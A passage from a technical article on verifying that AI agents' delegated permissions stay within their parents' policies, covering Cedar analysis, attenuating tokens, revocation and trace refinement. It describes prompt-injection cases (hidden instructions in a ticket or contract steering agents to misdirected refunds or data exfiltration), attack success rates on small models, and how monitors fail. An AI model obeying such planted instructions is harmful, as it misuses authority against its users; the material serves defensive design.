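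AWS also offers this comparison to its cloud customers as a check for newly granted access. The existing policy is the parent and the edited version is the child, and the check fails if the edited version allows any request that the existing policy doesn't.

In 2025, AWS released Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit for Cedar. It includes a compiler that turns policies into formulas and a command-line program that reports the four results for each kind of user, action and object. AWS presents the program as an example for developers to learn from and build on, so an organisation that wants to check every new child policy may have to write its own tool around the compiler.

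Torlak reports results for eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. A demonstration tool ran 1,527 queries on them in about 23 seconds. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. In three of the eight, the tool found likely authoring mistakes, such as a rule that another rule made unnecessary. None of these mistakes was a child policy exceeding its parent, and the largest application had only 15 policies. The results show that the method is fast for small policy sets, but they are little evidence of how often real child policies exceed their parents.

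### Soundness and completeness

A policy comparison is sound if containment holds whenever the tool reports it, and complete if every counterexample the tool reports is real. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound tool can approve a child policy that exceeds its parent. An incomplete tool can raise false alarms, and people may start to ignore it if it raises too many.

Hughes and Bultan's method was unsound because it limited numbers and strings, and incomplete because it used simplified functions. According to Torlak, Zelkova is sound but not complete. Cedar's comparison is both sound and complete, and AWS has proved this in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

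The documentation for Cedar's proofs describes a function, `verifyImplies`, that checks whether the first of two policy sets lies within the second. If the formula has no solution, the second set allows every request that the first allows. If it has a solution, the first set allows some request, with matching data, that the second denies.

Such proofs are useful because small mistakes in the compiler are easy to make and hard to find by testing. Suppose a policy forbids refunds when `context.amount * 100 > 50000`. For an amount above about 92 quadrillion, the product is too large for Cedar to store, so the rule ends in an error. Cedar skips rules that end in an error, so the prohibition doesn't apply. A compiler that used ordinary arithmetic would treat the prohibition as applying, and the solver could then miss a request that the policy allows. Torlak writes that the proofs caught subtle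 error-handling bugs during development.

Torlak's team used SymCert to build five analyses, including `verifyImplies`, and prove them all sound and complete in one work day. Writing the analyses took less than an hour, and the proofs took seven hours. The team could work this quickly because it had already spent 663 hours on the framework, 505 of them on proofs. The framework must also be updated as Cedar changes. When Cedar added support for dates and times, a developer needed eight days to extend SymCert and its proofs.

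### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the solver is correct. If the solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution, the tool will wrongly report containment. If the solver wrongly reports a solution, the error is easier to catch, because anyone can run the counterexample through both policies and check whether the restricted policy allows it and the parent policy denies it.

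The proof also applies to the version of the tool written in Lean. AWS's production service uses a translation of it into Rust, a faster language. Every day, AWS tests both versions on random inputs and compares the results. This is good evidence that the two agree, but it doesn't prove that they always do.

The comparison also assumes that the schema describes the system in use. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one policy permits any action "in" a list that contains `writeRepository` and `triageRepository`. Another has a separate rule for each of the two, and the requested action must match it exactly. The two policies are equivalent as long as neither action has others grouped under it. If somebody adds an action under `writeRepository`, the first policy permits it and the second doesn't. If the first were the child and the second the parent, containment would fail even though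 nobody had edited either policy. The comparison therefore has to run again whenever the schema changes.

Finally, the proof covers only well-formed data, in which every object that the policies or the data refer to has a record and no group contains itself. Suppose the parent forbids all refunds by trainee agents, and the child forbids refunds if the customer is under review or the agent is a trainee. With complete data, the child's rule is stricter. But if the application doesn't supply the customer's record, looking up the review status causes an error, and Cedar skips the child's whole rule. The child then allows a trainee's refund that the parent forbids. The solver doesn't report this case because the theorem excludes missing records, so the application has to refuse such requests itself.

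### Why Cedar has no loops

Cedar has no general loops or recursion (rules that refer back to themselves), so evaluating a policy always finishes, and the compiler can turn the policy into a formula of limited size. With unrestricted loops, the compiler couldn't determine in advance how many steps to describe. It would have to either stop after some number of steps and risk missing an error, or use a richer kind of formula that the solver might never finish solving. Cedar also allows multiplication only by a constant and limits text matching to simple wildcards.

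These limits exclude some useful rules. For example, a Cedar policy can't add up a list of items, so it can't check directly that the items in a refund come to at most $500. The application has to calculate the total and supply it to the policy. The solver can then compare the two policies' limits on that total, but it can't check that the application calculated it correctly.

Rego is more expressive than Cedar and is based on Datalog, a language for deriving facts from rules. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar as a competing language, argue that a tool for comparing Rego policies would be difficult to build, because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of Datalog programs. Comparing two simple Rego policies may still be possible, but an organisation can't count on getting an answer for every policy its developers write.

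An organisation that already uses Rego could write only the agent's limits in a simpler language and compare those. Otherwise it has to rely mainly on tests, which can show that a child policy exceeds its parent but can't show that it never does unless they cover every possible request.

### When several policies apply at once

An agent's permissions often come from more than one policy, so a comparison has to include all the rules that apply to a request. Comparing each policy separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose the child's rules are in two files. The first permits email to customers, and the second contains only a rule that forbids attachments. The second file allows nothing on its own, because it has no permit rule. If somebody deletes its only rule, it still allows nothing, so a comparison of the old and new versions reports "equivalent", even though the agent can now send attachments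 to customers.

Combining both files in Cedar only requires putting them into one policy set. AWS's cloud policies are harder to combine because some are attached to users, some to the resources they use, and some to whole organisations. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on Zelkova that models how these policies work together.

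In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a file in a storage folder that belongs to account 222. AWS denies the request if only the folder's policy grants access to account 111, or if only Ace's own policy grants access. If both do, AWS allows it, because the folder's owner has given account 111 access and account 111 has given that access to Ace.

A tool that checks the two policies separately gets the last case wrong. The folder's policy names account 111 but not Ace, so on its own it doesn't allow Ace's request. The tool would conclude that Ace has no access. If Ace were the child, a containment check built on this result could miss something that it can really do. Barnett and colleagues instead check the folder's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. Their model allows the request if no policy explicitly denies it and

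Ace's policy allows it ∧ (the folder's policy allows Ace ∨ the folder's policy allows account 111).

To test the model, they generated about 1,500 cases covering different policy types and combinations of allowing and denying. The model's results matched those of AWS's real authorisation software in every case. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and its results differed from the real software's in two edge cases. AWS then corrected the documentation.

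The tests focused on how policies combine and relied on Zelkova for the meaning of each individual policy. Unlike the proofs for Cedar, they don't establish that the model is right in every case.

Amazon uses the tool before changing the limits that apply across its own organisation. Two checks confirm that the new limits don't permit access that should never be allowed and don't block access that applications need. In a random sample of one million requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of responses took no more than 349 milliseconds. At that speed, an organisation could run the check each time somebody creates or edits a child policy.

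## Checking each hand-over of authority between agents

Agents delegate while they work, so it isn't enough for an engineer to compare a policy file with its parent once, before deployment. The support agent may start a child agent for customer 123, and that child may ask a third agent to issue the refund, all within a few seconds. Each hand-over creates a new child policy that needs its own containment check. The payment service that receives the final request may have no information about the agents in between, so it needs evidence that each policy in the chain stays within its parent.

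### A token that carries its own history

Agents usually hold authority as a token, a piece of signed data that a tool accepts as evidence of permission. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that support attenuation, which means deriving a grant no broader than the original. The holder of a token can make a narrower one for another agent without contacting the service that issued the original token.

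The proposal is an individual draft at the IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Niyikiza submitted version 01 on 15 June 2026, and it expires on 17 December. He works for Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation, so the draft's comparisons with rival designs come from an interested party.

Suppose the first token in a chain, the root token, lets the support agent refund any customer up to $500. The support agent derives a narrower token for its child:

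```
Root token (support agent)       Derived token (child)
refund:                          refund:
  customer: any value              customer: exactly 123
  amount:   0 to 500               amount:   0 to 100
```

To make a refund, the child sends both tokens with its request. The enforcement point needs only the request, the tokens and the public key of the root issuer, the service that signed the root token. It then checks six conditions, which the draft calls invariants:

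1. Issuer: the holder of the parent token must have signed the child token. Each token contains its holder's public key, so the enforcement point can use that key to verify the signature on the next token.
2. Depth: the root token has depth 0, and each later token is exactly one deeper than its parent. The root issuer sets a maximum depth, which later holders can lower but not raise.
3. Lifetime: the child token can't expire later than its parent, and its issue time can't be earlier than its parent's.
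4. Capabilities: every tool in the child token must appear in the parent token, and the child's limits on that tool's arguments must lie within the parent's.
5. Hash link: the child token must contain a hash of its parent, a short code computed from the parent's contents that changes if the contents change.
6. Proof of key possession: for each call, the agent must sign the tool's name, the arguments and the time with the private key that matches the last token in the chain.

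Only the capabilities condition compares permissions. The others ensure that the enforcement point is comparing the right tokens and that the right agent is presenting them.

The hash link shows which parent token a child token came from. The signature identifies only the agent that made the child token, and one agent can hold two parent tokens. Suppose the support agent has one for a billing complaint and another for a fraud case, and both allow the same refunds. A child token made for the complaint could also pass the other five conditions under the fraud case's token. Without the hash link, its permissions would still be within bounds, but any approval or cancellation tied to the fraud case would apply to the wrong work.

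Proof of key possession makes a stolen token useless without its key, but someone who copies a whole signed request could still resend it within about a minute. For payments and other actions with side effects, the draft therefore requires the enforcement point to remember which requests it has already accepted.

A chain can pass all six conditions and still benefit an attacker. Suppose the root token allows refunds to any bank account, and an attacker controls an agent in the middle of the chain. That agent can narrow "any account" to the attacker's account. The new grant is contained in the old one, so the enforcement point accepts it. Limiting the chain's depth reduces how many agents can do this. But Niyikiza warns that if the limit is too low, agents that can no longer derive narrower tokens may reuse broader ones.

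### Rules for comparing arguments

The child's limit on an argument is contained in the parent's if every value that meets the child's limit also meets the parent's. An SMT solver could answer this question, but the draft instead gives a fixed rule for each type of limit:

| Parent's limit | Child's limit | The child's limit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Exact value | The two values are the same |
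| Range | Exact value | The value is in the parent's range |
| Range | Range | Neither end goes beyond the parent's |
| List of allowed values | Exact value or list of allowed values | Every value is on the parent's list |
| List of forbidden values | List of forbidden values | It includes everything on the parent's list |
| All of several conditions | All of several conditions | Each parent condition has its own matching child condition that is contained in it |
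| Any of several conditions | Any of several conditions | Each child condition is contained in at least one parent condition |
| Any value | Any type of limit | Always |

For ranges, it matters whether the end points are included. If the parent allows amounts below $500, a child that allows amounts up to and including $500 fails the check, because it permits exactly $500, which its parent forbids.

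Adding a condition to an "all of" limit narrows it, but adding one to an "any of" limit widens it. If the parent allows a file to be any of PDF, CSV or XLSX, the child may drop XLSX but may not replace it with DOCX.

Two more rules cover arguments that contain several items, such as the recipients of an email. If the parent lists which recipients are allowed, the child can only shorten that list. If the parent lists recipients who must be included, the child can only lengthen it.

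**Adding an argument can break containment.** Suppose the refund tool also has an optional argument called `override_limit`, and the parent token lists only `customer` and `amount`. If a developer adds `override_limit` to the child's token, the child could make calls that the parent's token doesn't allow, even if the child's token strictly limits the argument's value.

It doesn't, because a token that limits any of a tool's arguments has a closed list of arguments. Each call must include every argument on the list and no others. The two tokens therefore allow calls of different forms:

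- The parent allows only calls with `customer` and `amount`.
- The child allows only calls with `customer`, `amount` and `override_limit`.

No call fits both descriptions, so the parent forbids every call that the child allows. Removing `amount` from the child's list would fail for the same reason. The draft therefore requires the child's list to contain exactly the same argument names as the parent's. To leave an argument unrestricted, the root issuer has to list it with "any value".

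The exception is a parent token that names a tool but lists no arguments for it. Such a token allows any call to the tool, so the child may add any limits. It would be dangerous for a child to replace its parent's list with an empty one, because that would remove every limit.

### Safe grants that the rules refuse

The enforcement point must refuse any combination of limits that the draft has no rule for. This prevents it from accidentally accepting a wider grant, but also causes it to refuse some safe grants.

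Suppose the parent has an "any of" limit that allows amounts of 0–50 or 50–100, and the child asks for 0–100. Every amount from 0 to 100 falls in at least one of the parent's ranges, so the child stays within the parent's limit, and a solver would confirm this. But the draft has no rule for comparing a plain range with an "any of" limit, so the enforcement point refuses the child.

Rewriting the child's limit as an "any of" with a single range of 0–100 doesn't help, because that range doesn't fit within either of the parent's ranges. The child has to repeat the parent's two ranges separately. Even a plain range of 0–40 fails under this parent, but it passes when written as an "any of" limit with one condition.

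A similar problem affects "all of" limits. Suppose the parent requires an amount to be at least 0 and at most 500, as two separate conditions. A child with the single condition "0 to 100" is stricter than both, but it fails the check, which requires a different child condition to match each parent condition. Repeating the condition in the child's token makes it pass.

These refusals never allow a child policy to exceed its parent, but they can block legitimate work. Developers who can't see why a narrower token failed may respond by giving agents broader ones.

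The draft lets others define new types of limit, provided they also define how to compare them. The comparison must always finish, never accept a child that is wider than its parent, and produce the same result in every implementation. One example is a limit on file paths whose comparison resolves `..` first. A new type could also use a policy language such as Cedar, but its definition would have to specify how to compare two policies as well as how to evaluate a single call.

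### How far the rules have been checked

Niyikiza describes the capability rules as the new part of the design, since the other conditions rely on established cryptography and validation methods. Work on verifying these rules is still in progress. For limits built from sets, he uses Alloy, which searches every case up to a chosen size and has found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values.

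This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out an error that appears only in larger cases. The draft leaves numeric ranges to an SMT solver and gives no results for them yet. Tenuo also runs randomly generated tests on its own software.

A mistake in these rules could let an agent exceed its parent's authority, because the enforcement point tests the call's arguments only against the last token. If the root token limits refunds to $500 but a faulty comparison lets through a child token with a $5,000 limit, the enforcement point would allow a $4,000 refund. An implementation could guard against this by also testing the arguments against every earlier token, since the refund would fail the root token's limit.

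### Other ways to narrow a grant

Macaroons are an earlier kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. The holder can narrow a macaroon by adding conditions but can't remove any, and a request must satisfy all of them. The narrower token therefore can't allow a request that the original would refuse, so nobody has to compare the two.

According to Niyikiza, the drawback of macaroons is that their conditions can take any form and the receiving service evaluates them only when a request arrives. His tokens use a fixed set of limit types, so anyone with the whole chain can check in advance that each grant is contained in its parent. Macaroons also don't require the holder to prove possession of a key, so someone who copies one may be able to use it.

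Biscuit is a later design that adds public-key signatures, which let a service verify a token without sharing a secret with the issuer. Its conditions are written in a variant of Datalog, so the service needs a logic engine to evaluate them. A holder narrows a token by adding checks, which avoids the difficulty of comparing two Datalog programs.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has a method called token exchange, in which an agent asks a central authorisation server for a token with narrower permissions and the server enforces the reduction. The server can record every hand-over, but it must be available each time one agent delegates to another. The new token may name the earlier agents in the chain, but those names don't prove that each grant was contained in the one before it.

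A simpler method is to allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission to make it. The result is the intersection of their permission sets, which lies within each of them. In a delegation chain, however, the intersection must include every agent:

U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Suppose the user may refund up to $1,000, the first agent up to $500, and the second agent up to $800. Intersecting only the user's and second agent's permissions gives a limit of $800, which is more than the first agent could delegate. Intersecting all three sets of permissions gives the correct limit of $500.

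Intersection also doesn't limit the grant to what the task needs. If the user and all the agents may refund any customer, an agent handling customer 123 can still refund customer 456. This violates least privilege, even though the grant is contained in every permission set.

### The confused deputy

An agent can exceed its grant without changing any token if it persuades another agent to act for it. In 1988, Hardy called this problem the "confused deputy". The deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

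Suppose the company also has a billing agent with standing permission to refund any customer up to $5,000. The child for customer 123 reads a ticket containing hidden instructions and asks the billing agent to refund $2,000 to customer 456. The billing agent issues the refund using its own credentials. The child's token still permits nothing beyond what its parent's token permits, but the child has caused a refund that its parent could not make.

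The error is treating the child's message as harmless. The mapping from the child's actions to the parent's events must include, for each message to the billing agent, every refund that the billing agent might make in response. The containment check then correctly fails.

In Niyikiza's solution, the billing agent acts under a token from whoever asked for the refund. The child derives a token for refunds of up to $100 to customer 123, and the billing agent presents it to the payment service. If the billing agent tries to refund customer 456, the service refuses. This works only if the billing agent can't use its own credentials instead.

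If a token covers several customers, a misleading message can still direct the refund to the wrong one. The payment service also has to match the number 123 to the right person.

### Two designs with test results

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against confused deputies. In one scenario, an agent asks a worker agent to format a summary of a confidential contract. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address.

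Each grant in the system specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may use, the operations it may perform, where it may send data and how much further it may delegate. A child agent's grant can't add to the permissions in its parent's grant. A monitor outside the language model keeps a table of all grants and checks every action. For example, if a worker agent's grant allows it to reply only to the user, the monitor blocks any message it tries to send to an outside address.

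The researchers gave two small open models 45 attacks each. Qwen2.5-7B attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The attempt rates may not hold for current models, which are much stronger. If the code worked, the monitor was certain to block every attempt, because each attack required something that the grant didn't allow.

A harder test included attackers who stayed within their grants. With no protection, 18 of the 26 attacks leaked secret data, compared with 3 under DelegateGuard. A simple list of allowed destinations also let through 3. All three leaks occurred in a code-review task whose legitimate output was a public comment. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing text stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

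In ten other cases, DelegateGuard blocked an action that the simple list permitted. In five of them the worker tried to act after somebody had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that the leaks through public comments are unavoidable for this kind of monitor. A monitor that ignores the content of a message must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret the same way when the sender, purpose, destination and other details match, so it can't allow the harmless comment without also allowing the leak.

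Their main safety claim is that the monitor permits an action only if an unbroken chain of active, narrowing grants connects it to the user's original grant. This claim depends on more assumptions, namely that a trusted component writes the original grant correctly, that the data has the right labels and that every action passes through the monitor. The first assumption matters a lot, because 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded when the researchers added a single unnecessary outside destination to the original grant.

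*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) uses a central service to control delegation. Agents can't sign tokens themselves, so they have to ask the service, which issues a new token only if its permissions lie within those of the old one. Patil calls this "enforced by construction", meaning that containment holds as long as the service works as designed.

To check the design, he described it in TLA+, a language for modelling systems, and had a program explore every state the model could reach. The program found no violations in about 2.7 million states. This is good evidence for the design at the sizes he modelled, but it doesn't prove that the roughly 350 lines of Python in his prototype are correct.

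The full system blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 harmless cases in a set of 516 scenarios. Patil wrote both the defence and the scenarios, and he notes that he built each attack category so that one of his checks could catch it. In his other tests, the system also blocked all 45 attacks that used different methods, such as altered file paths and letter case.

SentinelAgent also uses a language model to judge whether a delegated task matches the user's original intent. This check was much less reliable, and on its own it missed 20 of 23 attacks that used carefully reworded instructions. Its failures don't break containment, because the permission check doesn't depend on intent, but an agent can still misuse a call that its token allows.

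### Taking authority back

A child agent's grant may be within its parent's at first but exceed it later if the parent's grant is reduced. Suppose the support agent may refund up to $500 and gives its child a 30-minute token for refunds up to $300. Five minutes later, the company cuts the support agent's limit to $200. The child's token still passes every check for another 25 minutes, because the enforcement point compares it with the old parent token.

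To avoid this, containment has to hold at the time t of each action:

child's grant at t ⊆ parent's current grant at t.

In the extreme case, the parent's grant is revoked, meaning cancelled before it expires. It then permits nothing, so the child's grant must permit nothing either.

Niyikiza's draft doesn't provide a way to revoke individual tokens. The enforcement point can verify a chain without contacting another service, but it then can't detect that someone has revoked a token. The draft instead recommends short lifetimes, ideally no longer than a single tool call for the last token in a chain. Replacing the root issuer's key would revoke a token sooner, but it would also revoke every other token that depends on that key.

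DelegateGuard avoids this delay by checking a central table before each action. Revoking one grant also revokes every grant derived from it. This matters for queued work, because a worker may start after somebody has cancelled the task that created it.

Patil varies the delay in detecting revoked authority according to the tool's risk. Before using a high-risk tool, such as one that deletes records, an agent must ask the central service for approval. For medium-risk tools, agents check for revocations at regular intervals, and for low-risk tools, only a later audit reveals problems. An agent that checks every 10 seconds and makes 5 calls per second can make about 50 calls after its authority is revoked.

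In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes another compromise but has not yet measured how well it works. The enforcement point keeps its own copy of the revocation list and blocks all calls if that copy is too old. This limits how long an agent can use a revoked grant, but it also stops legitimate work if the copy can't be updated.

### Three children, one budget

Even with no delay, checking each grant against its parent can miss a limit that several children share. Suppose the support agent may refund up to $1,000 per session and delegates to three children. Each child may refund up to $400 in total. Every child's cap is below $1,000, so all three pass when somebody compares them with the parent one at a time. They can then do the following:

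| Event | Total for that child | Total for the session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Child A refunds $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Child B refunds $400 | $400 | $800 |
| Child C refunds $400 | $400 | $1,200 |

No child has exceeded its own cap, but the third refund takes the session $200 over the parent's limit. The check established that each bᵢ ≤ B, where bᵢ is a child's cap and B is the parent's. To guarantee the total in advance, the caps must instead satisfy

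b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where b₀ is the amount that the parent keeps for its own refunds. The same condition applies again if a child divides its share among agents of its own.

Niyikiza's basic tokens can't express even the $400 cap, because they limit each call separately. An agent whose token allows refunds of up to $400 can make three such refunds by itself. The depth limit doesn't help, because it restricts the length of a chain, not the number of child tokens. Each request contains only one chain, so the enforcement point can't determine from the request how many other tokens the same parent has created.

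One solution is to divide the budget among the children in advance, for example into shares of $400, $350 and $250. Somebody then has to record every share, which is easier with a central issuer than when agents create tokens on their own. Dividing the budget can also leave some of it unused, because if the first child makes no refunds, the other two still can't use its $400.

Alternatively, the children can share the budget, but then an enforcement point must track their joint history and count all their refunds against one total. If each child has its own counter, the total can still reach $1,200. Racioppi's design includes limits on cumulative payments, but how those limits should work under delegation is still an open question.

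Rules about the order of actions have the same weakness. The support agent is not allowed to email anyone outside the company after reading a payment record. If it lets one child agent read payment records and another send external email, neither child can break the rule alone. But the first can read a record and pass its contents to the second, which then emails them to a customer.

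## Comparing sequences of actions

Comparing permission sets misses both the leak through those two children and the simpler case in which a single child reads customer 123's payment record and then emails the customer.

To find such cases, a checker has to compare traces. An agent that may repeat even one action without limit has infinitely many traces, so the checker represents each policy as a machine with a finite number of states and compares the two machines step by step.

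### Policies as machines

A labelled transition system has a set of states, a starting state, and a set of steps between states, each labelled with an event. Its traces are the sequences of labels along all finite paths from the starting state, including the empty trace ⟨⟩. *Predictive Varanus* (2026), which presents a monitor for running software, describes its models this way and notes that their traces are prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a trace is also a trace.

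A state needs to record only the parts of the history that affect later decisions. For the support agent's email rule, all that matters is whether the agent has read a payment record, so the parent's machine has two states:

| Parent state | `refund` | `read` | `email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Stays in Unread | Moves to Read | Stays in Unread |
| Read | Stays in Read | Stays in Read | No step |

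Here `read` means reading customer 123's payment record, and `email` means emailing that customer, who is outside the company. The child's terms contain no rule about order, so its machine has a single state, Start. All three events are possible there, and each leads back to Start.

The child's machine must include every step that the child policy permits, even one that the language model would almost never choose. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how groups of agents coordinate, follows this principle in TLA+. It represents each decision by a language model as an open choice, such as "approve or request revisions", and the checker explores both branches, so the result doesn't depend on predicting which one the model will choose.

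### Exploring pairs of states

The standard algorithm for trace refinement runs both machines side by side:

1. Make the parent deterministic, so that in any state an event leads to at most one next state.
2. Put the pair of starting states on a list.
3. Take the oldest pair from the list. For each event that the child can perform there, look for the same event in the parent's state.
4. If the parent has no such step, stop and report the events that led to this pair, followed by the new event. This is a counterexample.
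5. Otherwise, let both machines take the step, and add the resulting pair to the list unless it has been there before.
6. If the list runs out, trace refinement holds.

The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs. Taking the oldest pair first ensures that any counterexample found is as short as possible. If the search finds none, the parent can follow every trace of the child, because the checker has confirmed that the parent has a matching step for each event in the trace.

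For the support agent and its child, the search looks like this:

| Child state | Parent state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unread | `refund` | Same pair |
| Start | Unread | `email` | Same pair |
| Start | Unread | `read` | New pair: Start, Read |
| Start | Read | `refund` | Same pair |
| Start | Read | `read` | Same pair |
| Start | Read | `email` | The parent has no such step |

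The checker reports ⟨read, email⟩. This is more useful than reporting only that the check failed, because an engineer can replay the two events and see which rule the child policy lacks.

One repair is to give the child the parent's email rule. The child then has two states, Before and After, and can't send email in After. The new search starts at the pair (Before, Unread) and reaches only one other pair, (After, Read). Neither the child nor the parent can send email there, so containment holds.

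The company could also remove the child's permission to read payment records or its permission to send email. But if the child's job is to tell the customer about a payment, none of these repairs will work, and the company has to decide whether to change the parent's rule.

### Adding the refund total

So far, the parent's machine leaves out the $1,000 session limit. Suppose all refunds are multiples of $100. The running total can then take 11 values, from $0 to $1,000. To include the limit, the machine has to track both this total and whether the agent has read a payment record, so it has 2 × 11 = 22 states.

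The repaired child obeys the email rule but still has no session limit. The checker now reports a counterexample of 11 events, all $100 refunds. The parent allows the first ten and forbids the eleventh, which would bring the total to $1,100. If the company adds a $300 session limit to the child, the child has 2 × 4 = 8 states, and the search examines 8 pairs without finding a counterexample.

The same method can detect that the three children with $400 budgets together violate the parent policy, if the checker treats them as one machine. Each child's total has five possible values, so the combined machine has 5³ = 125 states.

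The number of states grows quickly as policies track more information. If the parent counts in cents, the total has 100,001 possible values and the machine has 200,002 states, which a computer can still handle easily. But if the parent has a separate $1,000 limit for each of ten customers, even counting in $100 steps gives 11¹⁰ combinations of totals, or about 26 billion.

Checking the parent's rules one at a time avoids some of this growth. A trace is within the parent policy only if it obeys every rule, so the checker can compare the child with a two-state machine for the email rule and then with an 11-state machine for the total. Rules that are alternatives to each other, such as "a manager has approved the refund, or the total is below $200", have to stay in one machine.

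### When the parent has several possible states

If the parent is deterministic, the number of pairs is at most the number of child states times the number of parent states. For the 8-state child and the 22-state parent, that is at most 176 pairs, which a computer can check in almost no time. The child doesn't need to be deterministic, because the checker has to follow all of its possible steps anyway.

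In a nondeterministic parent, the same event can lead to several different states, and the parent allows a trace if at least one path matches it. Real agent policies can be nondeterministic. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies as regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. In one example, an agent has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob. Both tasks begin with an inbox search, so after the first search the policy's machine could be partway through either task, and only a later call determines which.

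The checker makes a nondeterministic machine deterministic by tracking the set of all states the parent could be in. A machine with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, and sometimes the checker needs most of them.

The standard example is a rule that looks back a fixed number of steps. Suppose the parent allows a payment only if the nth event before it was an approval, and the count starts again after each payment. The other possible events are `approve` and `work`. A nondeterministic machine can enforce this with states 0 to n:

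- In state 0, it can stay there on either event. On an approval it can also move to state 1, which amounts to guessing that this approval is the one that will count.
- From each of the states 1 to n − 1, either event moves it to the next state.
- In state n, it can make the payment and return to state 0.

This machine has n + 1 states. An equivalent deterministic machine can follow only one path for each sequence, so it has to record which of the last n events were approvals, which takes 2ⁿ states. For n = 20, the number of states grows from 21 to 1,048,576.

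With a nondeterministic parent, trace refinement is PSPACE-complete, like the comparison of policies with wildcards.

Antichain methods skip many of these sets. Suppose the checker has already examined a child state with the parent set {0} and now reaches the same child state with {0, 1}. Every trace possible from {0} is also possible from {0, 1}, so any counterexample from the larger set is also a counterexample from the smaller one. The checker can therefore ignore the larger set. The sets it keeps form an antichain, meaning that none contains another.

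If the child in the approval example may approve and work but never pay, the search starts with the parent set {0}. After `work` the set is still {0}, and after `approve` it is {0, 1}, which the checker can ignore. The search ends after one pair, whereas the basic method would go through all 1,048,576 sets when n = 20. Antichain methods don't help this much in every case, and they still take exponential time in the worst case.

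### Hiding internal events

Agents also do things that the parent's rules don't cover, such as passing messages to each other. A direct comparison would fail at the first such event, because the parent has no event with that name. Hiding solves this by removing the event's label. The child can still take the step, but it doesn't appear in the trace and the parent's state doesn't change.

Hiding is a basic operation in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), the theory that grew out of Hoare's work on traces. FDR is a tool that checks refinement between two CSP models. The following input describes the two children from the end of the previous section, one of which reads the payment record while the other sends email:

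```
channel refund, read, email, tell

Unread = refund -> Unread [] email -> Unread [] read -> Read
Read   = refund -> Read   [] read -> Read

Reader = read -> tell -> Reader
Writer = tell -> email -> Writer
Pair   = (Reader [| {tell} |] Writer) \ {tell}

assert Unread [T= Pair
```

An arrow means "and then", and `[]` separates alternatives. The line for `Pair` runs the two children together, requires them to perform `tell` jointly, and then hides that event. The last line checks whether every trace of the pair is also a trace of the parent. The check fails because the pair can perform ⟨read, email⟩, which neither the parent nor either child alone can do.

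Hiding the wrong event can conceal a violation. A useful test from Boiten's *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (2011) is whether an extra step in the detailed system changes anything the more abstract description can represent. In his example, the abstract system holds a collection of numbers and always removes the smallest. The detailed system keeps the numbers in a list and sorts it first. Sorting changes the list but not which numbers are in it, so a comparison can hide the sorting step.

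For agents, an event is safe to hide if it can't change the parent policy's state and the parent policy would never forbid it. Reordering the agent's own notes passes this test, but calling `export_report` doesn't, so the checker has to map that call to the parent policy's events.

Pedersen and Chalmers (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language*, recount a case that shows why an exhaustive search is worth the effort. The control software for an imaginary Mars rover could reach a state in which every part was waiting for another. By testing alone, engineers would have needed about 8 million seconds, or more than 90 days, for an even chance of seeing this happen. FDR found the fault immediately and produced a trace that led to it. (This fault was a deadlock, which takes a stronger comparison than trace refinement to detect, because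 a system that stops performs no forbidden event.)

Their own work shows that the model has to include the environment the software runs in. They used FDR to compare message channels in a programming language with a specification. Refinement held in both directions only if there were at least as many schedulers (the components that run processes) as processes. With fewer, some sequences that the specification allowed could not occur. An organisation that checks agents while they take turns on one scheduler could similarly miss traces that appear when the agents run in parallel.

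### Policies with unlimited memory

The search relies on both machines having finitely many states. Suppose an agent can start a sub-agent, which can start another, and so on without limit, and each agent pauses until its sub-agent finishes. Describing this requires a pushdown system, which is a finite machine with a stack that can grow without limit. If both policies are pushdown systems, trace refinement is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair.

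Checking that the child policy stays within its parent remains decidable if the child is a pushdown system and the parent has finitely many states. This is a good reason to keep the parent policy simple. A maximum delegation depth, like the one in Niyikiza's tokens, also helps because it limits the size of the stack.

If the child can run any program, verifying that it stays within its parent can be impossible, even when the parent is simple. Suppose the parent forbids all email, and the child runs a program and sends an email when the program finishes. The child stays within the parent if and only if the program never finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

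A checker can still search all traces up to a chosen length. Any counterexample it finds is real, but if it finds none, longer counterexamples may still exist. For example, a search limited to ten events would miss the eleven-refund counterexample.

Many practical policies are more complex than a small finite machine but much simpler than a general program. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies policies that store data and keep a counter for each key, such as the total sent to each recipient, and asks whether a given policy ever forbids anything. This question is a special case of containment, because a child that allows every trace lies within the parent exactly when the parent forbids nothing.

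Checking whether a restricted policy stays within its parent is undecidable if a policy can have two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. The problem is decidable, and in PSPACE, for a narrower class of policies in which counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed limits. This class is enough to express spending caps and rate limits.

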